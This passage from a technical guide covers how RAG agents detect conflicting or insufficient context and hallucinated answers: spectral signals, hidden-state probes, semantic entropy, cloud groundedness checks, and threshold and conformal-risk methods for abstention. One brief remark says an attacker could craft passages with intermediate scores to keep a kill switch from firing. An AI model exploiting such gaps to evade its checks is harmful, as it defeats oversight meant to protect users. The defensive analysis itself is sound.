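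A simple fix is for the agent never to answer when it has kept no passages. It could abstain, or search again if some scores are uncertain. Noël suggests further retrieval or human review for uncertain scores but doesn't include either in the algorithm. Noël also warns that an attacker might write passages that produce intermediate scores. Without this fix, one such passage would be enough to stop the kill switch from firing.

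### Where does the statement come from?

The algorithm checks each passage against a statement, but a user normally asks a question. A customer who wants to know how long she has to return headphones hasn't asserted anything that a passage could contradict. Noël writes the statement as s(q), a function of the question q, but doesn't define the function. The problem didn't arise in the experiment because Noël supplied the statements.

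An agent could draft an answer from memory and use that as the statement, but it would then judge the passages by whether they agree with its guess. If the model recalls an old 14-day policy, the agent discards the correct 30-day page because it contradicts the draft. The check also no longer comes before generation, because the model must write a draft first.

Another option is to take a statement from one passage and check the others against it. This could reveal that two policy pages give different return periods, but not which page is right. Checking five passages against one another in both directions would take 20 prompts. A vaguer statement, such as "The shop accepts returns of headphones", avoids having to choose an answer, but pages with different return periods may all support it.

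The method fits better later in an agent's run, when the agent has a statement to check. Noël also proposes checking each intermediate conclusion or planned action against the current context, which could catch an agent that reads "30 days" and then concludes that a customer has 90.

Even there, the check can only measure agreement. The shop's erroneous article supports the statement that customers have 90 days, so a perfect detector of contradictions would accept that statement. If the other two passages correctly give 30 days, the algorithm would keep the wrong article and throw away both correct ones. Models tend to follow false context. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard RAG system's accuracy fell to 15.0% when common misconceptions were injected into its context. A signal that rewards agreement with the context wouldn't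 catch those errors.

Noël acknowledges several of the limits. The experiment used short, templated prompts, and the results may not carry over to natural conversation, free-form writing or contexts longer than 512 tokens. Noël had not tested the method on standard RAG benchmarks with a real retriever or compared it with other hallucination detectors. The thresholds need recalibrating for each model family and size. Noël recommends using the kill switch as one safeguard among several.

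### Other tests of spectral signals

No independent replication of the contradiction test seems to have appeared by December 2026. Related experiments give reasons to doubt that low HFER is a general sign of contradiction.

Noël (2025) found the opposite pattern in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a month before proposing the kill switch. Logical errors such as "Two plus two equals seven" raised HFER in the final layer of three GPT-2 models, for example from 0.14 to 0.22 in the standard version, while ordinary factual errors barely changed it. The two results can both be right, because the earlier work used bare statements and older models, and measured the last layer instead of layers 2 to 5. But a developer can't assume that HFER will move in the same direction for another model, layer or kind of error.

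*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), a follow-up on tool use, looked for incorrect function names and arguments in 1,000 tool calls from each of three models. The headline result was that one measurement in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B caught 213 of 217 bad calls (98.2%). But only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were bad, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 with a precision of 21.7%, so the measurement added almost nothing. Its AUROC of 0.541 was close to chance.

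Combinations of five measurements did much better. On Mistral 7B, one combination reached an AUROC of 0.900 and caught 82.1% of bad calls with 60.5% precision. But the best layers and measurements differed between models. With four measurements in each of 32 layers, there are more than 260 million possible sets of five, so some may look good by luck. Noël describes calibrating on held-out data, but the reported counts cover all 1,000 calls, so it is unclear whether the final test was separate from the search for good features.

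*Geometry of Reason* (2026) applies the same family of measurements to mathematical reasoning. In an outside comparison, *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) tested how well spectral detectors identify wrong answers, rather than contradictory passages, on six open models and six benchmarks. Khazem's detector used a much fuller description of each layer's frequencies and learned from labelled examples. It beat a set of four of Noël's measurements, including HFER, by 2.4 AUROC points on average. A label-free version had a mean AUROC of 0.71. The relationship between its score and correct reasoning reversed on some mathematical benchmarks, so even this version needed a few labelled examples to establish whether a high score indicated correct or incorrect reasoning.

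Reported processing times also vary widely. Noël gives less than a millisecond of overhead for the kill switch, but 10 to 60 seconds for the analysis in the GPT-2 work and 10 to 50 milliseconds for a short tool call. Khazem measured about 12 milliseconds per layer on one processor core for up to 512 tokens. At that rate, four layers would take about 50 milliseconds per passage. The kill switch also has to run the model on a separate prompt for every passage. All this probably still takes less time than generating a long answer, but developers shouldn't plan around the sub-millisecond figure.

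### Training a probe on hidden states

A more direct approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors, or hidden states. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If the probe can distinguish conflicting context from consistent context, the hidden states must contain information that separates them, even if the model doesn't use it when it answers.

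Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained such probes on 16 open models with between 90 million and 32 billion parameters. They took 2,391 questions from three standard datasets and swapped the real names for invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then built three sets of five passages for each question:

- An answerable set, with one passage that contained the answer and four distractors.
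- An insufficient set, with five distractors.
- A conflicting set, with the answer passage, an altered copy that gave a different answer, and three distractors.

The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed the question and all five passages. Unlike Noël's method, it doesn't need a statement to check. It can also distinguish conflict from missing evidence, so the agent can respond differently to each.

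Across the 16 models, the probes chose the correct label out of three 69 to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was usually highest at a layer near the middle of the model. Probes on hidden states generally did better than probes on a few attention statistics, which suggests that methods using attention alone may miss useful information.

Huq and colleagues also tried instructing the models to decline or report a conflict. This table compares the best of four such prompts with the probe for some of the stronger models.

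| Model | Best prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 91% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 80% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% |

The large gain for Qwen3.5-27B is partly due to the use of a base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the study that reasons in text before answering, the probe was no more accurate than the prompts. However, it made fewer of the most dangerous errors, wrongly judging unreliable context to be answerable in 7% of test cases, compared with an average of 19% for the prompts. It is unclear whether probes would still help the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

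The test may also make conflict too easy to detect. Only the conflicting sets contain two nearly identical passages, so a probe could learn to recognise the repetition instead of the contradiction. Huq and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored only 36%, but such a classifier is poorly suited to noticing that two passages match. They also reworded the passages in 60 examples by translating them into another language and back. The probes still scored 83% and 80% on two models, but the reworded passages would have remained similar to each other. A better control would include two similar passages that agree, and Huq and colleagues don't report one.

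The probes' accuracy dropped when the question came before the passages instead of after them. It also fell when a probe trained on prompts with five passages was tested on prompts with 20, from 84% to 68% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 86% to 81% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. An agent's context often grows as it searches, so its developer would need to train the probe on contexts of many lengths.

Huq and colleagues tried four of their probes on RAGTruth, a collection of more natural RAG examples, without retraining them. This test had only two classes and no label for conflict. Accuracy was 84 to 92%, but macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight, was only 0.63 to 0.65, so the probes probably did well on the common class and poorly on the rare one.

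### Different conflicts appear at different depths

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, used a broader range of contradictions. Their dataset of 5,781 examples covers six kinds of conflict, including misinformation, changes over time, differences of opinion and contradictions that emerge only through reasoning. About 70% of the examples keep the original text from existing collections.

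They trained a separate probe for each kind of conflict at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most kinds reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle or later layers. Conflicts over dates and ambiguous names became detectable earliest, while misinformation and contradictions that required reasoning did so later. The order was broadly similar in gpt-oss-20b. This makes a fixed window of layers 2 to 5 seem risky for a general detector. However, Noël reports near-perfect separation in those layers, even though the coastal example requires a small inference from where Yara lives to whether she lives on the coast.

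Yang and colleagues also found that a model can carry a detectable sign of conflict and still handle it badly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in only 27.5% of misinformation cases and 24.8% of cases that required reasoning. GPT-5, now an old model, did better on misinformation, at 61.5%. Models also relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. When passages described different people or things with the same name, the first one accounted for 69.0% of the evidence's measured influence on the smaller Llama model's response. An external trigger could therefore be useful even when the model's answer shows no sign of disagreement.

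However, a probe for one kind of conflict may not work on another. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied code generation, where a model's memory of a programming library can conflict with newer documentation in its context. It found no strong linear sign of knowledge conflict in general, though some evidence of one began to appear in larger models. This doesn't overturn the other results, because it concerns conflict between memory and context rather than between two passages. But developers should test a probe on the particular conflicts their agent will encounter.

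A company that uses a closed model for its answers could still run a small open model beside it and apply a probe to the smaller model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a plausible candidate, given its 89% accuracy in the controlled test. The probe would depend on what the smaller model can detect.

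## What can be checked once an answer has been drafted?

Checks on a draft measure either the model's confidence in its answer or the answer's groundedness, which is whether the retrieved passages support its claims.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest confidence check is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer, such as "30 days, 90% sure". This works with any model, including one behind an API. But the model generates the "90%" like the rest of the reply, so such answers may not be right 90% of the time. A developer has to check that on questions with known answers before using the number.

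P(True) scores a drafted answer using the model's token probabilities, which not every API provides. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested a version in which the model first writes several answers to the question. It then gets a prompt that includes up to 20 solved examples, lists the model's answers, repeats its main answer, and asks whether that main answer is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "a" as its next token.

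### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked the same question again. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the differences, because "30 days" and "You can send them back within 30 days" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
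2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c, either from the probabilities of the answers in it or simply by counting them.
4. Compute the entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summing over the groups.

If seven of ten answers are 30 days, two are 14 days and one is 60 days, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. The table compares this with other cases.

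| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten for 30 days | 0 |
| Five for 30 days, five for 14 days | 0.69 |
| Seven for 30 days, two for 14 days, one for 60 days | 0.80 |
| Ten different periods | 2.30 |

*HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, here 2.30, to get a score between 0 and 1. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, not how likely the best one is to be wrong, so the five-five split scores lower than the seven-two-one split even though its most common answer has less support.

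Across five datasets and six open models, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True). Those models are now old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may have narrowed. A bigger problem for retrieval is that the models were answering from parametric knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left out the passages that came with some of the datasets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

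The grouping step can also fail by separating answers that agree. When asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. A support agent that alternates between "30 days" and "30 days from delivery" could trigger a false abstention in the same way.

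### How a passage can make a model consistent and wrong

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch errors that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Retrieval makes consistent errors more likely, because every sample draws on the same passages. If the context contains only the shop's incorrect 90-day article, all ten answers may well be 90 days, in which case the semantic entropy would be zero.

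*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested seven uncertainty measures on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. Ten answers per question were sampled from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with and without passages. One measure is roughly a count of the different meanings among the ten answers. For Mistral on PopQA, a set of factual questions, it averaged 4.18 without a passage and 1.08 with either a relevant passage or a deliberately irrelevant one. Some of the agreement with the irrelevant passage may have come from the model repeatedly declining to answer, but a trigger based on this measure would treat both contexts as equally safe.

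Soudani and colleagues then set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a passage is added. The last column shows what happened to semantic entropy for Llama 2 on PopQA. They calculated entropy with a different formula, based on the probabilities of the answers, so these figures aren't on the same scale as those in the example above.

| Model's answer after reading | Passage | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy, before → after |
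|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Supports the answer | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Changed | Contradicts the new answer, supports the old | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| Unchanged | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

For the first four rows, Soudani and colleagues used the dataset's correct answers in place of the passage. They counted a right answer as supported and a wrong one as contradicted. The second and fourth rows therefore show that reading passages made the model more confident even when its final answer was wrong. None of the seven measures satisfied all five axioms.

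The axioms also assume that the passages are true and don't contradict each other. A measure that satisfied all five would still assign higher confidence to "90 days" after the model was given the incorrect article.

Soudani and colleagues partly repair the measures by multiplying the uncertainty by a correction factor:

1.20 − 0.05a − 0.05b − 0.90g

Here a is how closely the draft matches the answer the model gave without passages, b is how well the passages support that earlier answer, and g is how well they support the draft. Each runs from 0 to 1. If a and b are both 0, the factor is 1.20 for a draft with no support and 0.30 for one with full support. The correction raised semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama 2 from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA, and by 0.06 to 0.08 on the other two datasets, when MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, supplied b and g. Nearly all the weight is on g, so the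 correction mostly adds a groundedness check to the confidence score.

### Zero entropy, wrong answer

Even without misleading passages, some models repeat the same wrong answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). On the trivia set, Qwen3 4B had a semantic entropy of about zero for many questions, some of which it answered correctly and others incorrectly.

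No threshold can separate answers that have the same score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers still accepts all 600, with an error rate of 10%. To get below that, the system would have to abstain on everything. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. With Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, the entropy-based methods couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% without declining almost every question.

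Adding a probe to semantic entropy generally improved the results, because the two methods made partly different mistakes. The probe was trained on the model's internal representation of the prompt to predict whether its answer would be correct. The main exception was the medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the probe didn't reliably help the system meet its target error rates. When the two methods were compared separately on the trivia questions, semantic entropy was the better detector for Llama 3.2 3B (an AUROC of 0.884, against 0.813 for the probe) and for Ministral. The probe was better for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma 3 4B.

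Qwen's 0.844 would look respectable in a comparison of detectors, even though many of its answers were tied at zero. Phillips and colleagues argue that developers should also test whether a system meets its target error rate on new questions. Their tests covered only short answers and small models, so larger models may behave differently.

### Checking the draft claim by claim

A groundedness check compares the draft with the retrieved passages and does not use the model's confidence. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) treats grounding as support from the evidence the system received, not as truth in the world. It also distinguishes between two kinds of failure, adding details that are absent from the passages and contradicting them.

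The usual procedure splits the draft into claims and gives each one, along with the passages, to a checking model that estimates whether the passages entail it. Suppose the shop's policy page gives customers 30 days from delivery and promises a refund to the original payment method, but doesn't mention postage. The table shows a possible draft with invented scores.

| Claim in the draft | Supported? | Score |
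|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days from delivery to return the headphones. | Yes | 0.97 |
| We'll refund your original payment method. | Yes | 0.94 |
| Return postage is free. | No | 0.08 |

The average score is 0.66. With a threshold of 0.6, a rule based on the average would send the whole reply, including the invented promise of free postage. A per-claim rule with the same threshold would reject the third claim. The system could then delete that sentence, write a new draft or abstain.

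Raising the threshold for the average score to 0.7 would block this draft, but a longer reply with nine claims that scored 0.95 and one that scored 0.08 would still pass, with an average of 0.86. An unsupported claim lowers the average less when more correct claims surround it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity* uses a stricter standard in its evaluation, labelling a response as bad if any sentence in it is bad.

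However, a per-claim rule produces more false alarms as answers get longer. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 14% of fully supported three-claim answers and in 40% of ten-claim answers. Deleting only the rejected sentences is less wasteful than abstaining, but can change the meaning of the rest. For example, a reply that loses the sentence "In-ear models have only 14 days" is worse than no reply for a customer with in-ear headphones.

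How the system splits the draft into claims also affects the check. "Returns are free within 30 days" combines a supported claim about the period with an unsupported one about the price. "It takes five days" can't be checked without the sentence before it. A checker that reads one passage at a time may reject a correct claim that needs support from several passages, as in the *Parasite* example.

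### What the cloud services offer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell groundedness checks, but they give the developer different controls.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Grounding and relevance of the response | Support for the whole answer and, optionally, for each claim | Whether the text is grounded, and which parts aren't |
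| Threshold the user sets | A minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99 | A citation threshold from 0 to 1, by default 0.6 | None |
| What happens on failure | Blocks the response, or only reports the problem | Returns scores and citations for the application to act on | Returns the result and can rewrite the text |

Amazon's relevance score measures whether the response answers the question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source names the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, and "The capital of UK is London" fails on relevance. An abstention might also score low on relevance because it doesn't supply what the user asked for, so developers should test how the service handles their agent's refusals.

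The service has two tiers. The default, Classic, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. Standard allows for reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests starting thresholds of 0.7 for those uses. The same response can get different scores in the two tiers, so a developer who switches must retest the thresholds.

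Google Cloud's grounding check treats each sentence as one claim. *Check grounding with RAG* gives an example answer about the film *Titanic*. One sentence is correct about the director, and another wrongly names Brad Pitt as a star alongside Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation because the whole sentence has to be right, even though Winslet is in the film. The answer still gets an overall support score of 0.54, so an application that accepted any overall score above 0.5 would send the error to the user. Google's citation threshold doesn't prevent this, because it only sets how strong the evidence must be for the service to cite it. A developer who wants to test each claim separately can turn on claim-level scores and apply a threshold to each.

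Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only a grounded or ungrounded verdict, and a slower mode that also explains the problem. Microsoft's *Quickstart* for a 2024 preview lists no threshold among the request parameters, but the response includes the share of the text that is ungrounded. A developer could set a threshold on that share, but it would have the same weakness as an average.

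Microsoft also offers automatic correction, which rewrites the draft to match the source. In one of its examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the draft says 5%. The source gives 4.5% as of July 2024, so the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected text leaves out the date, so the user can't tell that the figure may be old. Correction can also make a right answer wrong. If a model correctly recalled the shop's 30-day period but the search returned only the incorrect article, correction could change the reply to 90 days.

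### How accurate are the checks?

The three companies' documentation doesn't give error rates for these services. Independent tests of other detectors suggest that performance depends heavily on the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors, including a language model acting as a judge and a fine-tuned classifier, on four sets of RAG answers. On the sets where the errors arose naturally, no detector reached an F1 of 0.7. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are bad) and recall (the share of bad answers that are flagged). The detectors did much better on HaluEval, whose errors are artificial.

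Even those results may overstate the performance of two of the detectors, because the researchers chose thresholds that maximised those detectors' F1. All five did worse on contexts longer than 5,000 characters, where F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower than on shorter ones.

Sardana (2025) is more optimistic in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, where some of the checkers consistently detected incorrect answers with high precision and recall across six RAG applications. Sardana counted only incorrect answers as bad, not those that were merely unsupported, which may explain part of the difference. The study's code is in a repository belonging to Cleanlab, a vendor in this field, so the study is weaker evidence than an independent test.

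A threshold that works on one collection may fail on another. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) gives the example of a 0.5 cutoff that might catch 90% of errors on one dataset but 60% on another. A shop would need to test any of these checks on its own questions and help pages.

### The cost of checking late

Chen and colleagues timed 12 open models writing answers of at most 24 tokens. The median times ranged from 92 to 855 milliseconds, while RINSE, which needs no draft, took 36.5 milliseconds. Google advertises a latency below 500 milliseconds for its groundedness check, in addition to the time needed to generate the answer.

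Semantic entropy takes much more computation, because it needs about ten answers. The system can generate them in parallel, but it still has to group them by testing each new answer for entailment, in both directions, against one member of every existing group. That takes 18 tests if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

Waiting for a draft doesn't always give a better signal. On NeoQA, a dataset of invented news, Chen and colleagues tested four methods that analyze a generated answer. These methods ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones 50.3 to 52.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, while RINSE did so 77.3% of the time. For missing or partial context, it makes sense to check the passages first and use the draft check to catch what the model adds or gets wrong.

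Streaming shows the user a reply as the model writes it, so a check can finish too late to block a bad answer. AWS warns, for example, that its service may mark a streamed response as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. An application that needs to block such answers has to hold the reply back until the check finishes, which removes much of the benefit of streaming.

An agent may do harm before it drafts its final reply. Suppose the support agent reads the policy page, wrongly concludes that the customer has 90 days, and issues a refund on day 60. A groundedness check on its closing message could detect the error, but only after the refund has been issued. The check might even pass if the message just reads "Your refund is on its way", since the agent's records would support that.

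Some agent platforms don't apply the groundedness check. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets developers attach safety controls to an agent's tool calls, but the groundedness control is a preview feature that works only for models. Including it in an agent's settings has no effect.

A developer can work around this by checking each planned action, as Noël proposed for the spectral kill switch. Before the refund tool runs, the agent would have to state the claim that justifies the refund, such as "This customer is within the return period", and a checker would compare it with the policy page and the delivery date. Amazon's and Google's services can check text that the developer supplies directly, so they could run at this point. Checking delays every action, so it best suits tools whose effects are hard to reverse.

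## Where should the threshold be set?

Most of the checks described so far produce a score, and a developer has to choose the score at which the system abstains. That choice depends first on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

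q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, λ is 9 and the threshold is 90%.

He, He and colleagues (2026) derive the rule in this form in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. It is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to choose a label. In Chow's version, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, so the classifier should choose a label only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 is high enough, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. The two versions give the same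 threshold when c = 1/(1 + λ).

Chow's version is easier to apply when the costs are in dollars. Suppose a right reply costs the shop nothing, passing a question to a person costs $5, and stating the wrong refund period costs $50 on average. Abstaining then costs a tenth as much as an error, so the agent should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong reply about opening hours costs $10, the threshold for those questions is 50%, so one agent may need several thresholds.

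A developer could also state the threshold in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructing models in tests to answer only if they are more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The penalty is calculated from the threshold, so a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points. He et al. trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base to follow such targets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still about nine points short of the 90% target, so a developer can't assume that a model told to be 90% sure will be right 90% of the time.

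### The risk-coverage curve

A stricter threshold normally lowers both coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Looking at only one of them can be misleading. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model gives far more right answers but also more wrong ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

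The usual solution is to try many thresholds and plot selective risk against coverage. On this risk-coverage curve, a better system has lower risk at the same coverage. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports results across a range of thresholds for a RAG abstention rule. The table shows some of these results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the last two columns calculated for 1,000 questions.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers | Wrong answers |
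|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 612 | 228 |
| 0.10 | 81.2% | 25.2% | 607 | 205 |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 23.2% | 598 | 180 |
| 0.30 | 74.3% | 21.0% | 587 | 156 |

Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 removes 24 wrong answers and 11 right ones. Under the cost rule, a stricter threshold is worthwhile if λ times the number of wrong answers removed exceeds the number of right answers lost, which is true here even with λ = 1. A developer can therefore choose a threshold from the curve without knowing the probability that any particular answer is right.

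The curve is specific to one model and one set of questions. At a threshold of 0.30, coverage was 74.3% for Llama-3.1-8B but 66.2% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

A model trained to abstain usually gives only one point on the risk-coverage plot, whereas an outside threshold lets the developer move along the curve. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models only to answer correctly, then added a threshold on a separate confidence score. At the same coverage, the average selective risk was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train the model to abstain.

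### What calibration adds

A score is calibrated if it matches the chance of being right, so that about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. The risk-coverage curve doesn't require calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer squared every calibrated score, the order and the curve would stay the same, but an answer with a 90% chance of being right would now score 0.81 and fail a cutoff of 0.9. Calibration allows a developer to use λ/(1 + λ) directly as the cutoff.

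Language models' raw confidence is often poorly calibrated. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. Average confidence ranged from 74 to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3 to 80%. A developer can correct the scores using questions with known answers, or choose the cutoff directly from the curve. To test a cutoff on new questions, Phillips and colleagues use target calibration error, the average gap between the error rate a developer asks for and the actual rate.

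Calibration doesn't remove the minimum error rate that tied confidence scores create. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a generator that is wrong 10% of the time and assigns every output the same confidence. Even if that confidence is a calibrated 90%, no cutoff brings the error rate below 10%.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

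The sufficiency label is not precise enough to trigger abstention by itself, because models often answer correctly from insufficient context. In some of Joren and colleagues' cases, the question had only two possible answers, or the passages supplied one fact and the model had learned the other in training. Models also often gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, and the label does not catch those errors.

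Their alternative, selective generation, combines the label with the model's own confidence. For open models, they measured confidence with a version of P(True). For closed models, where the repeated calls this requires would cost too much, they asked the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. They then fit a logistic regression on past answers to predict errors from the label and the confidence.

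Suppose, with invented weights, that the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −2 + 1.5s + 3p

Here s is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's confidence.

| Context | Model's confidence | Combined chance of being right | Decision at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.8 | 0.87 | Answer |
| Sufficient | 0.3 | 0.60 | Abstain |
| Insufficient | 0.8 | 0.60 | Abstain |
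| Insufficient | 1.0 | 0.73 | Answer |

The label changes how confident the model has to be, but it doesn't settle the decision.

Selective generation raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10% on Gemini, GPT and Gemma models from 2024. The gain over using confidence alone exceeded 10 points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, but on MuSiQue the label had zero weight in the regression. Gemma answered only 18.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so its confidence already predicted most of its errors.

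Applying the last row of the table to the headphone question would be a mistake, because a right answer from memory would be luck. A developer could require sufficient context for questions about the shop's own rules and use the combined score for general questions, such as how Bluetooth pairing works.

A regression also removes the need to guess how the signals should combine. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system with fixed cutoffs that abstains if two evidence scores are both low, or if a separate model call classifies the question as unanswerable from the context. The system abstained in only 13.3% of the cases where it should have.

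### Conformal risk control

A cutoff that kept errors to 5% on past questions may have done so partly by luck. Conformal risk control chooses the cutoff with a margin for that luck. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to complete agent runs:

1. Collect n past runs. Give each a risk score, and have someone label whether it failed.
2. For a candidate threshold t, count the failed runs with a risk score of t or less. These are the F(t) failures that the system would have let through.
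3. Compute (F(t) + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Choose the largest t for which this figure is no higher than the target α.

With 199 past runs and a target of 5%, the condition is (F(t) + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05. The developer can therefore raise the threshold as long as it lets through at most nine failures.

The extra 1 in step 3 stands for the next run. Its outcome is unknown, so the calculation uses the worst case, in which the run fails and the system lets it through. The method assumes that the past runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. The next run is then no more likely than any other to be one of the failures, so its expected loss can't exceed the worst-case average in step 3.

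Exchangeability applies between runs, so the steps within a run can depend on one another. An agent that searches badly and then calls the wrong tool counts as one failed run. Opoku and Banahene stress that the score and the label should cover the searches and tool calls as well as the final message, because that message can hide an earlier failure.

The guarantee limits the share of all runs that the system both lets through and gets wrong, so the error rate among the runs it lets through can exceed that limit. If the system lets through half of its runs, a 5% limit allows a 10% error rate among those.

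Kotte's version limits selective risk itself. Suppose the system would answer m of the calibration questions at some threshold, with an error rate of r. The threshold passes if

r + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) ≤ α

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it until one fails this test. For a target of 10% and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 5.5 points with 500 answered questions, so the observed error rate has to be 4.5% or lower. With 100 answered questions, the margin is 12 points, so no threshold can pass even if every answer is right.

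Other bounds need fewer questions. If every answer is either right or wrong, an exact binomial bound can certify a 10% error target from 22 answers, all correct, as long as the developer chose the threshold beforehand. Kotte tested three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 5 to 20%. The bound above certified a threshold in 51 combinations, and the most powerful bound did so in 80. In the main run, no certified threshold produced an error rate above its target on the test questions.

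### The least a system must abstain

Many of those combinations failed because the models made too many errors to begin with. Kotte gives a simple lower limit on abstention. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, α the target, and M the largest possible loss on one question. If the system answers a share p of the questions, the answered ones contribute at most αp to the average loss, and the rest contribute at most M(1 − p). So

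μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

which rearranges to

abstention rate = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

Suppose the system gets 30% of questions wrong, the target is an error rate of 10% among the answers it gives, and a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. The system must abstain on at least (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 22% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, reaching the target with that minimum would mean withholding 222 of the 300 wrong answers and none of the right ones. That leaves 78 errors in 778 answers, or about 10%.

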